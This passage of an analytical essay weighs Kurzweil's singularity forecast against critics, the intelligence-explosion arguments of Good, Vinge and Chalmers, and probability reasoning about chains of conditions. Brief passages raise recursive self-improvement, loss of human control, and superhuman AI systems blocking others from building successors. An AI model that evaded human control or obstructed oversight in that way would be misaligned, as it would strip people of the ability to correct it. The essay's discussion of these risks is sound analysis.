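M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint in time and α sets how steep the rise is. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When the curve reaches 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher, and at half the ceiling it is twice as high. Someone looking at early data therefore can't easily tell which curve the data follow.

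Modis also answers Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, arguing that a series of small ones lies within a larger one, which also levels off. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess illustrates growth that doesn't level off. If the first doubling takes fourteen years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, then after fifteen doublings, in about twenty-eight years, a century's worth of change fits into some eight hours. Bess compares this with a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles very rapidly until it uses up its fuel or blows it apart.

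Some larger ceiling must exist, but Modis has trouble locating it. He correctly points out that an exponential has no "knee", or point where it suddenly turns upwards, because the apparent bend moves with the chart's scale. Yet he uses that knee to estimate how much growth remains. In his 2012 examples, growth starts to seem dramatic at 7% to 13% of the ceiling, so he concludes that at most a fourteenfold increase remains. He could fit curves for oil and population that had already begun to flatten, but he had to assume where the ceiling was for Moore's law.

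His own forecasts show how hard ceilings are to predict. He wrote that internet use had already reached its limit in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would level off at 33% within ten years outside the US and the European Union. Internet use went on to pass both figures comfortably, though he did expect a later wave of growth after a lull.

Modis's forecast of milestones has fared better, at least by his own reckoning. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and then ever closer together until change became infinite in the early 2020s. The logistic curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the exponential's milestones appeared. He suggests that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering could be the milestone due around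 2033.

This result weakens Kurzweil's case less than it may seem to. Change did not become infinite, but Kurzweil never said it would, as he reminded another critic in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). Someone also has to decide what counts as a milestone, which is especially hard for the past few years. If hindsight distorts the lists of milestones, that distortion undermines Modis's logistic curve as much as Kurzweil's exponential.

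Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, reached a more drastic conclusion in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took 7,198 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The smooth curve he fitted to the results peaked in 1873. US patents per head peaked in 1916. He calculated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit (what is worth building, as opposed to what physics allows) and would reach 95% in 2038.

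Kurzweil told Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary. The complaint is fair, because the list counts thirty-seven separate events involving space shuttle missions, which is hard to reconcile with a measure of important innovations. The same complaint applies to Kurzweil's milestones. The patent decline was also partly temporary. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, stbalbach quotes a review that found more recent figures had climbed back to 95% of the peak.

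A more basic difficulty is that Huebner counts innovations per person, while Kurzweil's forecast depends on the total. Huebner himself says that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population grew faster than innovation did. Gwern calculates in *long stagnation* that if each scientist became half as productive while the number of scientists grew 3.75 times, total output would still rise by more than 80%. Huebner also allows that the limit may lie in the human brain rather than technology, and he lists AI among the inventions that might overcome it. On that reading, the decline he describes would end if Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI came true.

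Forecasters have thus drawn an exponential, an S-curve and a bell curve from the same history, depending on what each counted. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that prominent debates about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technological change works, more than about the machines. The milestone data fit that description, since they are too weak to support Kurzweil's law or to show that progress is about to stall.

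### Failure and delay

Critics often confuse the claim that some condition will never be met with the claim that all the conditions will be met, but at different times, so that at least one is met after 2045. The two claims have different consequences.

If T₁ to T₆ are the years in which the six conditions are met, the trajectory is complete only when the last of them is:

T = the latest of T₁, T₂, …, T₆

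If nanobots prove impossible, there is no such year and the trajectory fails. If five conditions are met by 2040 and nanobots arrive in 2080, then T is 2080. That one delay would make Kurzweil's date wrong by thirty-five years, but the merger he describes could still happen. Only a condition that can never be met would rule it out.

Most of the critics' evidence concerns delay. Allen and Greaves suppose that a singularity "might one day occur" but expect it to take a very long time. Aaronson thinks Kurzweil's vision is compatible with all known laws of physics and might happen if humanity survives long enough. He doubts only that it will happen before 2045, or even before 2300. The complexity brake, if it works as described, slows understanding but doesn't prevent it.

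Modis says in his title that the singularity "cannot happen", but he limits his argument to the twenty-first century and regards forecasts over several hundred years as closer to fiction. Huebner comes nearer to predicting outright failure, because an economic limit might mean that nanobots or brain interfaces are never worth building. Aaronson suggests that uploading might turn out to be a mistaken goal, which would also be an outright failure, though he gives no particular reason to expect it. The forecast would also fail if a catastrophe ended technological civilisation, which Aaronson and Bess both take seriously as a possibility.

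A long enough delay can cause a condition to fail, since it leaves more time for a war or a collapse to intervene. It can also change the outcome even if all six conditions are eventually met. If human-level AI arrived in the 2030s and a safe connection to the brain only in the 2080s, people would spend half a century alongside machines they could not merge with. By then the machines might have transformed the world without the merger that Kurzweil puts at the centre of his forecast.

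## A shorter chain: superhuman AI without brain emulation or merger

Kurzweil's forecast would fail if human-level AI arrived in the 2030s but no safe connection to the brain ever followed. A singularity could still happen, according to an argument forty years older than *The Singularity Is Near*, because it requires only intelligence far beyond today's human level, reached by any method.

### Good's argument

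I. J. Good set out the reasoning in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
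4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

By Good's definition, the machine would be better than humans at designing machines. An intelligence explosion might still not follow, because each new machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount until the gains became negligible. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason in the passage why the gains would not shrink.

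The definition also leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He had described a similar progression in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. These cost ratios were guesses, as was his date of 1978 for the whole development.

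Good believed that designers would need to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, which people would train much as they teach a child. He also considered simulating every neuron, at ten dollars each, but doubted that anyone would provide the hundred billion dollars. His argument treated copying a brain as optional and did not involve merging with the machine.

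### Vinge's four routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, widened the argument from one kind of machine to four ways of reaching greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
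- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Any one of these four routes would be enough, and Vinge took their number as an extra reason for confidence. But the routes are not independent, because all four would suffer if computers stopped improving. Vinge noted that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in a revised text he added that the biological route does too, indirectly.

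He described how that might happen. Some researchers in the early 1990s suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed. If so, the computers of the time could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Engineers might then fail to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, and performance would level off. People would have very powerful machines, but none would "wake up" and no runaway growth in intelligence would begin.

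Kurzweil's merger resembles the interface route. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Yet most of the projects he suggested need neither surgery nor nanobots. They include chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and better use of the internet. He also discussed direct links to the brain, and judged that adding a new fast channel would be vastly harder than using an existing one such as the optic nerve.

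Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that window remain.

### Chalmers's premises and what could block them

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average person, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

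Each of his three premises includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, whereas a structural obstacle would mean that they lack the ability. Defeaters can occur at any stage, and the table places each where it fits best.

| Premise | Main reason for it | How it could be false | Possible defeaters |
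|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: there will be AI within centuries | Unguided evolution produced human intelligence, so people should be able to produce it faster | The brain may use processes that nobody can reproduce artificially | A war or accident halts technology; people decide against building AI |
| Extension: AI will lead to AI+ within decades | Engineers can usually improve a program or learning method that works | People may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves | Governments prevent further development |
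| Amplification: AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades | A better designer can build a still better designer | Gains may shrink with each generation | AI+ systems don't want successors, or stop others from building them; energy or money runs out |

Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle to superhuman AI. When he discussed with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether governments might prevent it, they agreed that the United States would not try to, because a foreign power might then develop it first.

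The amplification premise rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Good's argument needs something like the first pattern. Chalmers finds it plausible because small differences among human designers already lead to large differences in what they build, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

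The argument also works without a single scale of intelligence, provided that machines can use one ability, such as programming, to improve that same ability, and that it is linked to the other abilities people care about. If the link is weak, machines could become extraordinary programmers while remaining mediocre at science or at settling disputes. Chalmers considers the strength of these links an open question.

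His point most relevant to Kurzweil's list is that brain emulation is only one way to reach AI, alongside machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming. Emulation also doesn't lead beyond the human level by itself, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. To go further, researchers would have to run the copies faster, modify them, or learn enough from them to build something else.

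The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define his terms, but the 2010 paper defines them. Chalmers deliberately kept his timetable loose. Prinz (2013) infers from the stated periods that no one now alive will see superintelligence unless lifespans grow dramatically, but this treats a generous upper limit as an estimate. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, though he would have been surprised to see it before 2040. In 2010 he agreed with Kurzweil's critics that software was the main bottleneck.

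### Forking paths

These authors all allow more than one route. In *Technology Forecasting: The Garden of Forking Paths*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that forecasters who overlook alternative routes become too pessimistic about technology in general. They picture an invention as a series of necessary steps, find one that looks impossible, and conclude that the invention will never arrive. But engineers can often replace a step, approximate it, overcome it with brute force, or redesign the system so that the step is unnecessary. Refuting one design therefore doesn't show that the goal is impossible, since other designs may still work.

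Allen and Greaves used bird flight to show how much a programmer must know to simulate a living system. Branwen uses it to argue instead that people can achieve a result without copying nature's method. A sceptic could have told the Wright brothers, correctly, that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but would have been wrong to infer that people would not fly. People have flown using balloons, propellers, jets and rockets. Branwen also rejects dismissals of cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, that multiply a series of 10% chances, because several of the supposedly necessary steps have substitutes. Multiplying six probabilities for Kurzweil's conditions risks the same mistake.

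Branwen's main historical examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme. He says that both projects pursued several methods in parallel, "with money no object", and that at least one method worked. The Manhattan Project fits this description well. It produced bomb material by enriching uranium and by making plutonium in reactors, and it tried several methods of enrichment. When its physicists learned in 1944 that their plutonium would not work in the gun-type bomb they had planned, they switched to another design.

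Apollo is a weaker example. NASA compared several ways of reaching the Moon, but in 1962 it chose one, in which a small lander would leave a ship in lunar orbit and later return to it. After that, the rocket, the lander and the rendezvous all had to work. Apollo had become a particular system, and Branwen accepts that thinking in chains is useful for engineering one.

Both projects also had advantages that a search for superhuman AI may lack. Governments spent enormous sums on a single goal, and the physics was largely known. By 1939 experiments had shown that splitting uranium released neutrons, which could split more uranium. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence that engineers could use to predict which program will reach the human level. The human brain proves that such intelligence is physically possible, but it gives little indication of how long the search will take.

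People also remember successes more readily than failures. Physicists have pursued fusion power since the 1950s with many magnetic and laser designs, but no fusion plant yet sells electricity. Chalmers observed in 2010 that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult, and that one method after another had raised hopes and then disappointed. Measuring how much parallel routes help would require listing the goals that once had several promising routes, then counting how many were reached and when. Branwen gives examples but does not provide such a count.

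He does accept that a chain of steps is sometimes the right model. A law of physics may rule out every route, or all routes may pass through one difficult step. His example of the second case is a proposed method of selecting human embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and probably has only one effective procedure. His argument works against critics who rule out superhuman AI because one method looks blocked, but it doesn't establish when superhuman AI will arrive or how likely it is.

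### Which conditions remain

The shorter chain requires only three of Kurzweil's six conditions: computing power, human-level software and self-improvement. A superhuman program does not need nanobots or the joining of brains to machines. Understanding the brain is also no longer required, though it could help produce the software if other methods stall.

The shorter chain still requires AI that can improve itself. Human engineers might push AI somewhat beyond their own level without self-improvement, but the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described begins only when machines take over the design work.

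A singularity of this kind is at least as likely as Kurzweil's, because his trajectory includes all three remaining conditions. How much more likely it is depends on which conditions are doubtful. Someone who doubts only the nanobots should find it much more likely. Allen, Greaves and Aaronson mostly doubted the software, which the shorter chain still needs.

Branwen's reasoning applies to the merger as well. People might merge with computers without the nanobots Kurzweil describes, either by connecting their brains to computers with surgical implants or by moving their minds into computers altogether. But every method would have to carry a great deal of information between a living brain and a machine, or copy the brain, and that difficulty may be unavoidable.

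### Who makes the argument now

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion* that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI. They thought an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

Anthropic made part of this case about its own products in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It says that this trend, taken far enough and with enough computing power, points to a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and says it has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026)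 quotes the company's co-founder Jack Clark on the prospect that each version of its model Claude could build the next.

Anthropic's definition mentions neither brains nor nanobots. It is also weaker than Good's claim, because a model could build its successor unaided and still improve on itself only slightly. Anthropic is judging its own work, partly from previously unpublished data, so outsiders have reason to want independent evidence.

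People who take the prospect seriously don't agree on what to do. According to Scientific American, Anthropic thinks recursive self-improvement could raise the risk of people losing control of AI, and wants the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Axios reports that OpenAI said in a December 2025 post that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

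The AI researcher Jeremy Howard does not want AI development to slow down. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, he says that AI self-improvement should be opened up and made as democratic as possible. He adds that if the company with the best model favours slowing down, it should bar itself from using that model for frontier research while everyone else keeps access. Otherwise, he argues, the frontier advances and the company's power grows.

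### What people lose without the merger

Kurzweil predicts that people will become superintelligent themselves, while the shorter chain supports only the prediction that something will. Chalmers describes four possible outcomes for people in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation from the machines, life as their inferiors, or integration, in which people become superintelligent too. Kurzweil predicts integration, but the shorter chain is compatible with all four. Good thought it might be reasonable to value an ultraintelligent machine at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes, but conceded that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant.

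Leaving out the brain may also remove a safeguard. Chalmers expects systems that start from human brains, by emulation or enhancement, to keep roughly human values. Designers who don't start from a brain would have to instil those values, and the values would have to survive every later generation of machines.

The merger could still come afterwards. Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help engineer the connection. But people would then get it only if the machines, or whoever controlled them, chose to provide it. Chalmers thinks that anyone who hoped to keep pace with AI in the long run would probably have to give up the biological brain entirely. Vinge's best hope was that humans would become their own successors, but he questioned how much fellow feeling a mind that had grown so far could have for the person it used to be.

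## How the probabilities of several conditions combine

Dropping the merger from Kurzweil's forecast can't make it less likely, yet people often find a detailed story more believable than a plain one. Psychologists call judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone the conjunction fallacy.

### Linda and the forecasters

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the fallacy with a description of an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Yudkowsky (2006) reports in *Re: Anti-singularity spam* that 85% of 142 undergraduates at the University of British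 Columbia chose the second.

Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students seem to have judged how well each phrase fitted Linda, and "feminist" fits her better than "bank teller" does. An earlier version of the experiment hid the two statements among six others, and students went wrong just as often in that version.

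Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, and gave significantly higher figures. The invasion made the suspension easier to picture by supplying a reason for it, but both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

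In another experiment, 125 students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. They would win $25 if the sequence they picked turned up in twenty rolls. Sixty-five percent chose GRGRRR over RGRRR, although anyone who rolls GRGRRR has also rolled RGRRR. When the experimenters explained this, 76% agreed and changed their bets.

### The 2006 exchange about Kurzweil

Yudkowsky gave this account on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, after a subscriber asked what he thought of Kurzweil's predictions. He considered Kurzweil a serious and honest futurist. His largest criticism was that *The Singularity Is Near* "includes far, far too many details to be true". He wrote that someone is necessarily more likely to create AI than to create it by reverse engineering the brain. Likewise, smarter-than-human intelligence of some kind is more probable than smarter-than-human intelligence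 that arrives through brain–computer interfaces and medical nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky admitted that this criticism is incomplete, because it would apply equally to a detailed physics textbook. If a textbook makes a thousand independent claims, each with a 99.99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 90%. If each claim has a 99% chance, the combined chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. A critic therefore has to show how doubtful Kurzweil's details are, not just count them. Yudkowsky named some details he thought improbable but told readers they had no reason to take his word for it.

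In his reply, *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, Richard Loosemore (2006) began by disputing the experiments. He argued that people who see "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" will probably take the plain phrase to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which makes the popular answer sensible. He had a similar explanation for an experiment in which one group of students gave a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake a higher probability than another group gave a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The second group may never have thought of earthquakes.

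Loosemore offered these as possible explanations that would need testing. They don't explain the bet on the die well, which he didn't discuss. The students could see both sequences and had little room for misreading, and most of them accepted the correction.

A futurist who lists several trends may not mean that all of them must happen. They may be likely contributing factors, or partly independent arguments for one conclusion, and in either case multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake. Kurzweil's three estimates of the brain's computing capacity, based on the retina, hearing and the cerebellum, are partly independent arguments of this kind. If one of them were wrong, the other two would still point to roughly the same figure.

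Doubts about nanobots, by contrast, do count against the merger Kurzweil describes, however loosely he meant the list.

### Nielsen's three steps

The conjunction rule gives only an upper limit. An actual estimate needs conditional probabilities. P(B|A) is the probability of B in a world where A has happened, and for any two events:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

If A has no bearing on B, P(B|A) is the same as P(B). The two can differ greatly when A and B have a common cause, or when A helps cause B.

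The physicist Michael Nielsen applied this rule to the singularity as Vinge described it. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, breaks it into three events:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they are far more intelligent than people.
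- C: the result is an enormous transformation of the world, which is the singularity.

Since C can't happen without B, and B can't happen without A, the probability of a singularity is:

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

Nielsen didn't argue for a particular value of each factor. He asked what range of values a reasonable person might hold.

| Factor | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
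| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Singularity within about 100 years | 0.2% to just over 70% | About 1% to 50% |

Nielsen excluded more extreme probabilities because nobody understands intelligence well enough to justify them. Someone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance is claiming deep insight into how thought works and how it compares with computing. People also tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment he cites, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He concluded that anyone who dismisses the singularity needs a careful argument that it won't happen.

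An anonymous commenter objected that the result depends on how many steps Nielsen divides the argument into. Someone could insert an event between B and C, for example that the machines take any interest in the physical world. If each of the two resulting steps is given a probability of 0.2 to 0.9, the probability of going from B to C ranges from 0.04 to 0.81. Nielsen replied that nothing changes, because p(C|B) equals the product of the two new factors.

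His reply is mathematically correct. Cutting an event into more steps doesn't change its probability, so the new factors have to multiply to the old one. But the commenter had found a real problem with how Nielsen chose his numbers. A range of 0.1 to 0.9 reflects general ignorance, and anyone who applies it to every step gets an answer that depends on the number of steps. The commenter then listed seven steps for which, on Nielsen's logic, a reasonable person could defend any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The product of those seven probabilities could be anywhere from one in ten million to 48%.

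Nielsen checked the commenter's estimates by combining some of the steps. Several of them lie between inventing the software for a human-level AI and letting the AI run long enough to develop. Low probabilities for all of these steps imply a 99% chance that somebody designs a working AI and nobody uses it. Hardly any important technology has gone unused for long, so Nielsen inferred that the individual probabilities were too low.

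His check is useful for any list of conditions, as long as people can judge the combined step from experience. There are historical examples of inventions that nobody used, but none of machines that redesigned themselves until they surpassed their makers.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky later warned against the opposite of the mistake he had found in Kurzweil. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains the term with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to get through six stages and had at best an even chance at each.

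By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Arbital says a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015. Silver's more likely error was assuming that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the others.

That is a failure to use conditional probabilities properly, and knowing the formula doesn't prevent it. Silver certainly knew it. It is hard to imagine a surprising success and then revise one's beliefs as far as one would after seeing it happen. Arbital describes several other ways in which a long list leads to a small number:

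- The forecaster overlooks alternative routes. Trump won so many delegates that the contested convention in Silver's last stage never took place.
- People prefer middling probabilities. A cautious forecaster who never goes above 90% can't give ten steps more than a 35% chance, or twenty steps more than 12%.
- A sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to list more steps.

The same reader can overestimate the probability of Kurzweil's forecast because its detail makes it seem plausible (the conjunction fallacy) and underestimate it after dividing it into stages and multiplying their probabilities (the multiple-stage fallacy). According to Arbital, people who have learned about the conjunction fallacy may find arguments that multiply many probabilities especially persuasive.

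Multiplying stages in this way is correct for any set of events that must all happen, so the errors lie in the numbers and the choice of steps. Yudkowsky's advice never to do it therefore goes too far, and one election is weak evidence against a general method.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) defends the method, which Yudkowsky had criticised him for using. He had estimated the chance that cryonics would work by multiplying the probabilities of many steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and he saw only one main route to revival. He wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough, so he was not a motivated sceptic. He conceded that an early version contained so many "other" categories that unspecified problems alone had a 75% chance of causing failure.

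His best example of success is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a process such as a purchase. They estimate what share of people will get through each stage and multiply the shares, which jefftk says works much better than guessing the total. A business can get the conditional probabilities by observing how many of the people who reached one stage went on to the next. Nobody has such records for a singularity, so forecasters have to guess the probabilities. The method still makes them think through the steps, but the accuracy of the product depends on the accuracy of their guesses.

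### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to apply the method to AI. It was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for no more than a human would cost, which they set at $25 an hour. To estimate the chance of reaching it, they estimate the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

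| Step | Probability | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | Twenty years is short, and AI scientists have often been overconfident |
| AGIs learn faster than people do | 40% | Some skills need slow feedback from the real world |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | It may need an enormous amount of computing |
| Robots become cheap and good | 60% | Human bodies repair themselves and use little energy |
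| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Factories and power plants must go up much faster than today |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | Governments may slow development |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | An expensive superintelligent AI might advise people to slow down |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips |
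| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | Engineered diseases become a greater risk |
| Depressions don't prevent it | 95% | A severe slump has about a 10% chance of occurring by 2043 |

The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4%. The five technical steps at the top have a combined probability of about 1%, and the five conditions for avoiding derailment reduce that by a little more than half.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that almost any ten probabilities multiply to a small number, and they defend their list against two possible errors. The first is overlooking parallel paths. They say they chose generic steps that don't depend on any particular algorithm, and the only firm technical commitment they mention is that the AI will almost certainly run on semiconductor chips. The second is using unconditional probabilities. They say several of their figures would be quite different without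 the conditions. For example, they expect a world on its way to transformative AGI to build chip factories far faster than today's world, but also to face a higher risk of war and regulation.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the steps aren't separate requirements, because better algorithms need less computing power and abundant computing power can make up for poor algorithms. He compared the estimate to asking how likely the sum of five random quantities is to be above average, and answering 1 in 32 because each of the five has an even chance of being above its own average. The right answer is 1 in 2, since a high value for one quantity can offset a low value for another. He later granted that the entry's cost estimates include algorithms far more efficient than the brain, but said this left him unsure what the other percentages stood for.

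Sanders answered that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, which should account for links between the steps. But conditioning accounts only for correlation. It doesn't help if a step is unnecessary, and Christiano had argued that people could fall short on one step and still reach the goal by doing better than expected on another.

Much of the disagreement about cost is over how much computation the brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess that it performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least ten thousand times the 10¹⁶ calculations a second that Kurzweil used in 2005, though they allow for AGIs that need much more or much less. Christiano objected that if their estimate were right, computers should be hopeless at many things they already do. He thought that people use more than 1% of their brains to drive, which would imply at least 10¹⁸ operations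 a second, but he estimated that the computers in self-driving cars perform closer to 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument, but replied that those cars still coped badly with crowded car parks, rare events and unfamiliar cities, and that handling these might take far more computation.

Other objections concern the five derailments. The forecasters give the technical steps only a 1% chance of all happening by 2043, so if they do all happen, they will probably happen just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or pandemic to intervene afterwards. Sanders explained that the derailments come earlier, and that each figure is the chance of avoiding a delay beyond 2043 in a world otherwise on track. Christiano saw this as a reason not to treat war as a separate event. He argued that war is a factor that lengthens the timetable, and that a fair list would also include factors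 that shorten it.

Another participant in the discussion showed how much this asymmetry could matter by adding three events that might speed up progress: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligent AI, and an economic boom that pours money into the field. If each has a 5% chance of putting progress back on schedule, the overall estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and would make the estimate much higher. But the calculation is generous, because it assumes that any one of these events could make up for every technical shortfall, even in worlds that would otherwise miss the deadline by decades.

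Christiano and Sanders agreed that they differed most over how quickly AI would improve itself. This also seems to be what has changed most between 2023 and late 2026. Anthropic now says it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which makes the 60% estimate for algorithms look low and gives some support to those who expected AI to speed up the other steps. The estimates for regulation and AI-caused delay look less certain than before, because an AI company, and not only a hypothetical superintelligent machine, is asking for the option to slow down. The estimate for robots is harder to reassess, since better software alone doesn't produce a cheap and durable body.

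If both software steps were now certain and nothing else changed, the product of the probabilities would rise only to 1.7%. If the cost target were certain too, it would reach about 10%. In practice, those changes would also affect the later steps, because very cheap and capable AI would need fewer new chips and could help to design robots. The passage of time alone has had a small effect. If the risk of a derailing war were spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first three without one would raise the chance of avoiding one for the whole period from 70% to about 74%.

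None of these figures is a probability for Kurzweil's singularity. Transformative AGI must be cheap and able to do physical work, but a machine could pass a Turing test without meeting either condition. An intelligence explosion could start with a few very expensive systems inside a laboratory, so a reader who accepts the 0.4% could consistently give it a higher probability. The merger needs nanobots and a connection to the brain, neither of which is among the ten steps.

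### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to show how alternative routes and dependence between conditions affect the combined probability. They aren't estimates for Kurzweil's conditions. Suppose a forecast has six conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

Now suppose that they share a driver, such as the steady fall in the cost of computing that Kurzweil expects to help every field at once. The driver has a 70% chance of continuing. If it continues, each condition has a 95% chance. If it stops, each has a 45% chance. Any single condition is still 80% likely:

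0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80

But the chance that all six hold is now about 52%:

0.7 × 0.95⁶ + 0.3 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.52

The joint probability doubles even though each condition, considered alone, still has an 80% chance of being met. It rises because each success is evidence about the driver and makes the next success more likely. The chance of meeting the next condition is 87% after one success and about 94% after five, when only the last condition remains. A forecaster who kept multiplying by 80% would repeat Silver's error.

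But if the driver stops, the chance that all six conditions hold is less than 1%. If we know only that each condition has an 80% chance, the combined chance could be anywhere from zero, if at least one condition always fails, to 80%, if they all hold or fail together, depending on how the conditions are related.

Alternative routes follow a different rule. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model of a disaster disjunctive if any one of several conditions can bring the disaster about. The same idea applies to a goal that engineers can reach in more than one way, which was Branwen's point about technology. If two independent routes have probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one works is:

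1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Suppose one of the six conditions gains a second route that has a 50% chance of working, independent of the first route and the driver. That condition's probability rises from 80% to 90%. The table shows how this affects the whole forecast and compares it with two larger changes.

| Case | Independent conditions | Conditions with a shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| Six conditions, one route each | 26% | 52% |
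| A second route to one condition | 29% | 53% |
| A second route to every condition | 53% | 64% |
| Only three conditions needed | 51% | 63% |

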